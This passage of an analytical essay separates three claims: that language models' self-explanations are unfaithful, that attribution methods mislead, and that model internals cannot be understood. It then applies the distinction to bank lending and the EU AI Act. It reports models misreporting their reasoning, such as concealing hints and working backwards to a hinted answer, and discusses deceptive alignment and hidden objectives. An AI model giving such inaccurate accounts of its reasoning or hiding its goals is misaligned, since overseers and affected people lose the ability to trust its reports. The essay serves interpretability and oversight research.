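One of Amodei's reasons for studying internals is that asking a model whether it is deceitful is unreliable, which he compares to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He gives this as a reason to want interpretability to succeed, not as evidence about whether it will. Cammarata's argument doesn't depend on self-reports either, and much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that writes no text.

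Barez and colleagues are more cautious than either. Their survey covers work on editing the information stored in a model, steering the model and monitoring it, but they say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. They also list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the field, and treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many. They distinguish a "pragmatic" approach, aimed at particular safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one that seeks complete understanding. The pragmatic approach could succeed even if the ambitious one never did.

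Whether researchers understand a model well enough therefore depends on what they need to do with it. They can already show what changed some answers, and probes can help flag some kinds of misconduct. But no current method lets them certify that a model has no hidden objective, and the argument about exceptions is a good reason to expect certification to remain difficult.

### A barrier in principle?

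Hendrycks and Hiscott don't claim that understanding is impossible in principle. They want researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, which identifies such patterns and strengthens or suppresses them, and they say they have used it to make models more honest and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. This is also a way to study and change internals. If it works as well as they say, people can understand something useful about what happens inside a model. (They have a stake too, since they want to move resources away from mechanistic work while promoting an approach from their own research.)

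Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has come closer to claiming that there is a barrier in principle. According to the Xataka article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, he said in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might get some interesting clues. He placed more hope in breaking the process by which an AI reaches its answers into parts people can interpret. Xataka doesn't quote him explaining the fundamental reasons, so they are hard to assess. Bengio has since served as a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, though that doesn't mean he has changed his mind.

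Hyperdimensional quotes a worry from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who helped found the field, that a large fraction of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If he is right, complete understanding is impossible, but researchers could still understand the part they can observe.

The strict claim that nobody can understand any of a model's internals is false. Researchers have worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for instance, and have confirmed parts of that account by intervening on the model. Whatever would make a model deceive people may well be much harder to find than the mechanism for addition, but that is a prediction about how far the research will get. Researchers can test it by planting deceptive behaviour in models and trying to trace the mechanism.

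## Does any of the claims support another, and what does merging them cost?

Writers who merge the claims rarely spell out how one leads to another. Written out, the step from self-reports to internals looks like this:

- Premise: language models often misreport how they reached their answers.
- Conclusion: nobody can understand their internals.

The claim that self-reports are unfaithful is about the text a model produces, while the claim that its internals cannot be understood is about weights and activations. Inferring the second from the first requires another premise, such as that self-reports are the only way to learn about a model's internals, or that every way fails for the same reason.

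### The missing premise

Self-reports are not the only way to learn what influenced a model, because researchers can find influences in the activations that the text leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), researchers gave models hints, kept the cases in which the chain of thought never mentioned the hint, and trained probes to identify the hinted option from the activations. In one example with a Qwen model, the probe's accuracy fell partway through the chain of thought and rose again towards the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hinted option as it approached its answer, without saying so in the text.

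Explanations that models give afterwards show a similar gap. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B rarely mentioned the expert's opinion, although its activations showed which option the expert had named.

Neither result provides much understanding of the model. The hint is part of the prompt, so the activations must contain information about it, whether or not the model uses that information. Still, the researchers learned something the model hadn't reported, which shows that self-report isn't the only way to learn about a model's internals.

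The evidence also indicates that these methods fail for different reasons. A self-report can be wrong because nothing forces the text to match the model's computation. SHAP can mislead because scores that must add up to a fixed total can't also show whether slightly increasing an input, such as income, would improve the outcome. Sparse autoencoders can disagree because separate training runs find different features in the same activations. Training a model to explain itself more honestly would not fix the problems with SHAP or sparse autoencoders.

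### From weak attribution to unknowable internals

The argument from attribution has a different gap. Its premise is that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps often mislead, and its conclusion is that nobody can understand the network. The conclusion follows only if anything people could understand about a network would show up as reliable scores for its inputs.

Attribution methods disagree even about very simple models that people understand, such as logistic regression and the function that outputs 1 if either input is 1, so their disagreement doesn't show that a model can't be understood. A list of input scores also leaves out intermediate steps, such as the "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin", so a researcher could understand such a step perfectly without improving the scores.

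Some writers mention several weaknesses together without concluding that AI internals cannot be understood. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says in one sentence that LIME and SHAP require too much computation to run on models with billions of parameters, and that chain of thought often favors plausibility over faithfulness. Faster computers would help with the first problem but wouldn't make a chain of thought more faithful. The paper treats the general understanding of internal mechanisms as a separate goal, so it doesn't suggest that either weakness makes that goal unreachable.

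Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, criticise post-hoc and mechanistic methods on different grounds. They write that post-hoc explanations are often inconsistent or open to manipulation, and that mechanistic work takes a lot of labour and doesn't scale to the most advanced models. The labour required is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that AI internals cannot be understood.

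The claim that AI internals cannot be understood doesn't support the other two either. If it were true, a model's self-reports might still be accurate, and researchers could still test them by changing the input, though they couldn't check them against the internals. Unreliable self-reports also don't count against SHAP, an attribution method that doesn't use them.

### Could the failures have a common cause?

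Someone could defend merging the claims without saying that one proves another. If several methods fail for related reasons, their failures are some evidence that the next method will fail too. At least three shared causes are plausible.

Complexity can make both a model's chain of thought and its internals harder to interpret, because a model may reach an answer by several routes at once. In the November 2026 revision of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues use the square root of 144 as an example. A model might simultaneously recall the fact, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the chain of thought, the model may still answer 12. The same redundancy makes internals harder to study, because when a researcher disables one component, another may take over. Barez and colleagues also say that distributed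 computation makes precise interventions difficult.

A second cause is that researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons in advance, so they can't check an explanation against them. Sengupta and colleagues complain that metrics for explanation quality often measure proxies, such as sparsity, instead of whether the explanation identifies a real cause.

The third cause is that people tend to accept a convincing explanation. Sengupta and colleagues use the term "explanation theater" for compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, and apply it to mechanistic research as well. A researcher who labels a feature "poor district" after reading a few passages can fool herself much as a loan officer can when he reads the sentence about missed payments.

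These are good reasons to be cautious about every kind of explanation. How far should they raise anyone's confidence that the internals are beyond understanding? An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that people can and can't understand a model's internals. She believes that unfaithful self-reports are 80% likely if people can understand the internals and 90% likely if they can't. She then learns that the self-reports are unfaithful. By Bayes' rule, the probability that nobody can understand the internals is now

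(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Her belief has risen from 50% to about 53%. The shift is small because 90% isn't much more than 80%. It would be the same if unfaithful self-reports were 45% likely in one case and 40% in the other, because it depends on the ratio between the two figures, not on how common unfaithful self-reports are.

The two figures should probably be close, because understanding a system doesn't make its statements true. A ten-line program could refuse every applicant from a poor district and always print "two missed payments" as the reason. Any programmer could understand the program completely, but the printed reason would be wrong nearly every time.

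A run of failures might seem to add up to much more. Suppose five methods fail, each with the same probabilities as before. The result depends on how the failures are related:

| Relation between the failures | Chance that all five fail if people can understand the internals | Chance that all five fail if they can't | Belief that they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both cases | 33% | 59% | 64% |
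| A shared cause makes the methods fail together in both cases | 80% | 90% | 53% |
| A shared cause operates only if people can't understand the internals | 33% | 90% | 73% |

If one cause makes all five methods fail whether or not people can understand the model, the four failures after the first give the regulator no further evidence that the model can't be understood. A shared cause supports the argument only if it is unique to models that nobody could understand.

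The three causes above don't seem to depend on the internals being impossible to understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, and researchers traced both. Attribution methods have no agreed right answer even for a function with two inputs. People would also believe a plausible sentence from the ten-line program. So the real situation is probably closer to the middle row than to the last one.

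A comparison between models could justify a larger shift. If self-reports were unfaithful in only 30% of the models that researchers understood well and in 90% of the others, the regulator's belief would rise to 75%. Methods that examine the internals would provide more direct evidence. If independent teams with full access kept failing to find mechanisms that someone had planted in a model, that would be far stronger evidence about internals than any number of misleading chains of thought.

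Successes in understanding AI internals also count as evidence. They have already refuted the strict form of the claim that internals cannot be understood, so weighing the evidence matters only for weaker versions, such as the claim that nobody will understand a model well enough to rule out deception.

### Evidence that contradicts the conclusion

Some evidence against self-reports also counts against the claim that AI internals cannot be understood. When researchers show that a model's explanation is false by examining the model, they must have understood the relevant part of it. The best-known example is Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method. Using this example to argue that internals are unknowable relies on researchers' knowledge of how Claude adds.

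Barez and colleagues describe another case from Lindsey and colleagues. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation that included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. The researchers' analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A reader could have suspected this from the text, but the evidence came from the analysis of its internals.

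A person could accept such a case and still hold that nobody understands the model completely, but they couldn't use the case as evidence that nobody understands any of it. The argument from complexity has a milder form of this problem, because the idea that models compute along many routes at once comes partly from research on their internals.

Most evidence against self-reports is behavioural, so it avoids the contradiction. The hint experiments would have given the same results even if the network were completely unintelligible. They are consistent with the internals claim but give it almost no support.

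Researchers can learn a good deal from behaviour alone. To study how a hint takes effect, *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting the model from different points in its chain of thought and seeing how the final answers change. This can show whether the hint causes one obviously bad step or its influence builds up subtly over many sentences.

Barez and colleagues sort failures of chain of thought by what it takes to detect them:

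| Failure | Example | How someone can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer that something else caused | A hint changes the answer, and the text doesn't mention it | Change the prompt and compare the answers |
| The model corrects an error without saying so | The text gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses 13 | Read the text carefully |
| The model uses a shortcut that the text omits | Claude describes carrying the 1 when it adds | Examine the internals, because the text can be coherent throughout |

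Only the kind of evidence in the last row depends on understanding something about the internals. A policy paper that cites "research showing that chains of thought are unfaithful" may be referring to any of the three kinds, so anyone writing such a paper should check which kind they have before using it to argue about what people can know.

### Giving up on access to internals

Merging the claims can lead policymakers into two opposite mistakes. One is to stop demanding access to a model's internals because its chain of thought has proved misleading. Unreliable self-reports are a reason to seek other evidence, and the internals are a separate source of it. Barez and colleagues draw this conclusion in the 2025 version of their paper and recommend methods such as activation patching to ground explanations in the internals.

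No regulator appears to have made this mistake explicitly. The nearest real proposal comes from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who suggest that supervisors permit some hard-to-explain models that perform much better than simpler ones. They call this an "explainability waiver". Besides stability tests, its safeguards might include automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations.

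The case for the waiver is based on performance, not on misleading chains of thought, so it isn't an example of the mistake. But none of the safeguards gives an outside examiner access to the model's weights. If a supervisor granted waivers because it believed nobody could learn anything from the weights, providers would have one less reason to open them to examiners.

Existing rules on models from outside providers show how much this matters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half the firms in a British survey only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. US guidance accepts that banks may have to rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs respond to changes in inputs. The United Arab Emirates is much stricter and forbids firms to treat an outside model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

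The US approach is sensible where a bank can't get access, but it shouldn't become a reason to stop asking. The UAE rule, read literally, would exclude every current language model, because nobody fully understands any of them. Neither approach mentions self-reports, and both would be easier to apply if they specified what kind of understanding a bank needs and for what purpose.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that checking a chain of thought against activations takes a lot of resources and that the more detailed methods often scale poorly. A regulator could therefore reasonably limit such checks to high-risk uses. That decision would depend on how many resources the checks need and how good they are, which policymakers can review as the methods improve.

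### What the applicant is entitled to

The opposite mistake is to treat a chain of thought, or a scientific advance in understanding internals, as fulfilling a duty to explain a decision to the person affected. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

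The bank's loan model would very probably fall under this article, because the list of high-risk systems covers assessments of people's creditworthiness. The bank has the duty because it uses the system; the company that built the model does not. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the right doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, or apply where another EU law already provides it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

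It is less clear when Article 86 starts to bind banks. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which would exclude Article 86, in chapter IX. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the delay more broadly, as applying to the obligations on high-risk systems. To be safe, a bank should probably prepare as if the duty already applied.

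Article 86 sets out what the person must receive but leaves the method open, and it mentions neither chain of thought nor model internals. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must let people effectively challenge the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the related point that an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision.

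A self-report can fail this test even when it is easy to read. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of two missed payments, when the real reason was her district, she may spend a year improving her payment record and then get another refusal. She also loses the chance to complain about the use of her district, which might have been her best argument.

A finding about internals can have the opposite problem of being true but useless to her. Suppose the bank tells her that transferring one activation at layer 20 from another application restored 80% of the difference between "approve" and "refuse". The bank could translate this into a statement that her address counted against her, and that the model approved an otherwise identical application from a wealthier district. But it could have learned that without examining the internals, by changing the address and running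 the model again.

Article 86 requires some information that even a perfect account of the network would leave out. To explain the system's role in the procedure, the bank has to say whether a loan officer reviewed the recommendation, how often officers overrule the model, and what happened in this case.

No law or official guidance seems to state that a chain of thought is enough to meet Article 86 of the AI Act. The closest example is a research paper, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures whether models justify their decisions equally well for different demographic groups. It says justifications of unequal quality satisfy the letter of Article 13 of the Act, because an explanation exists, but may fail its spirit.

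The concern about unequal treatment is valid, but the paper treats text written by the model as the explanation the law requires. A model could give every group equally clear and detailed justifications that were all false. Article 13 also mainly concerns what providers must tell the organisations that use their systems. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) separates this duty from the right Article 86 gives affected people.

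A revised count by Barez and colleagues suggests that researchers often put this kind of trust in chain of thought. Unlike their earlier count of 1,000 papers, it separates papers that only showed the text to readers from those whose methods depended on it. In 15.2% of the papers, the researchers presented chain of thought to people as an explanation but didn't rely on it for their main results. In another 21.7%, the methods or safety arguments depended on the text being an accurate account of the model's computation. That share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous robots. These figures are again estimates, and a paper's claim about its own system is not a claim of legal compliance.

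Among those writing about model internals, Sengupta and colleagues come closest to the mistake. They argue that models should come with "audit hooks" that let regulators trace decisions to internal circuits, and that records of how a model's representations developed can satisfy documentation requirements under the AI Act. This is reasonable for the auditors, insurers and buyers they have in mind, although they admit that the tools don't yet scale to the most advanced models. It would become a mistake if a bank gave the same records to a refused applicant and considered its duty met.

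*We Need Explanation Cards* makes the more modest proposal that whoever provides an explanation attach a card stating its limits. The card could help both professionals and the people affected. For example, it might warn the applicant that a score of 0.45 for her district doesn't mean that moving would get her the loan. This would discourage people from reading more into a score than the method supports, though it can't correct a wrong explanation.

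### One sentence, rewritten

The sentence to rewrite is the warning by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that explainability techniques "have limitations when applied to more complex AI models such as LLMs". With separate evidence for each claim, the same warning could read:

Language models' explanations of their answers can leave out what changed those answers. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME often disagree and can be fooled, though most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than today's language models. Researchers have traced some steps inside language models and confirmed them by intervention, but they can't yet certify that a model has no hidden objective. Many providers withhold their models' weights, so a bank often can't run such studies itself.

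The new version is much longer, but a supervisor can act on each part of it. She can tell the bank to test a stated reason by changing the application, and to rerun the model before relying on a high SHAP score. She can also ask the provider to give an independent examiner access to the weights. She could do little with the original sentence except lower her expectations or restrict the model.
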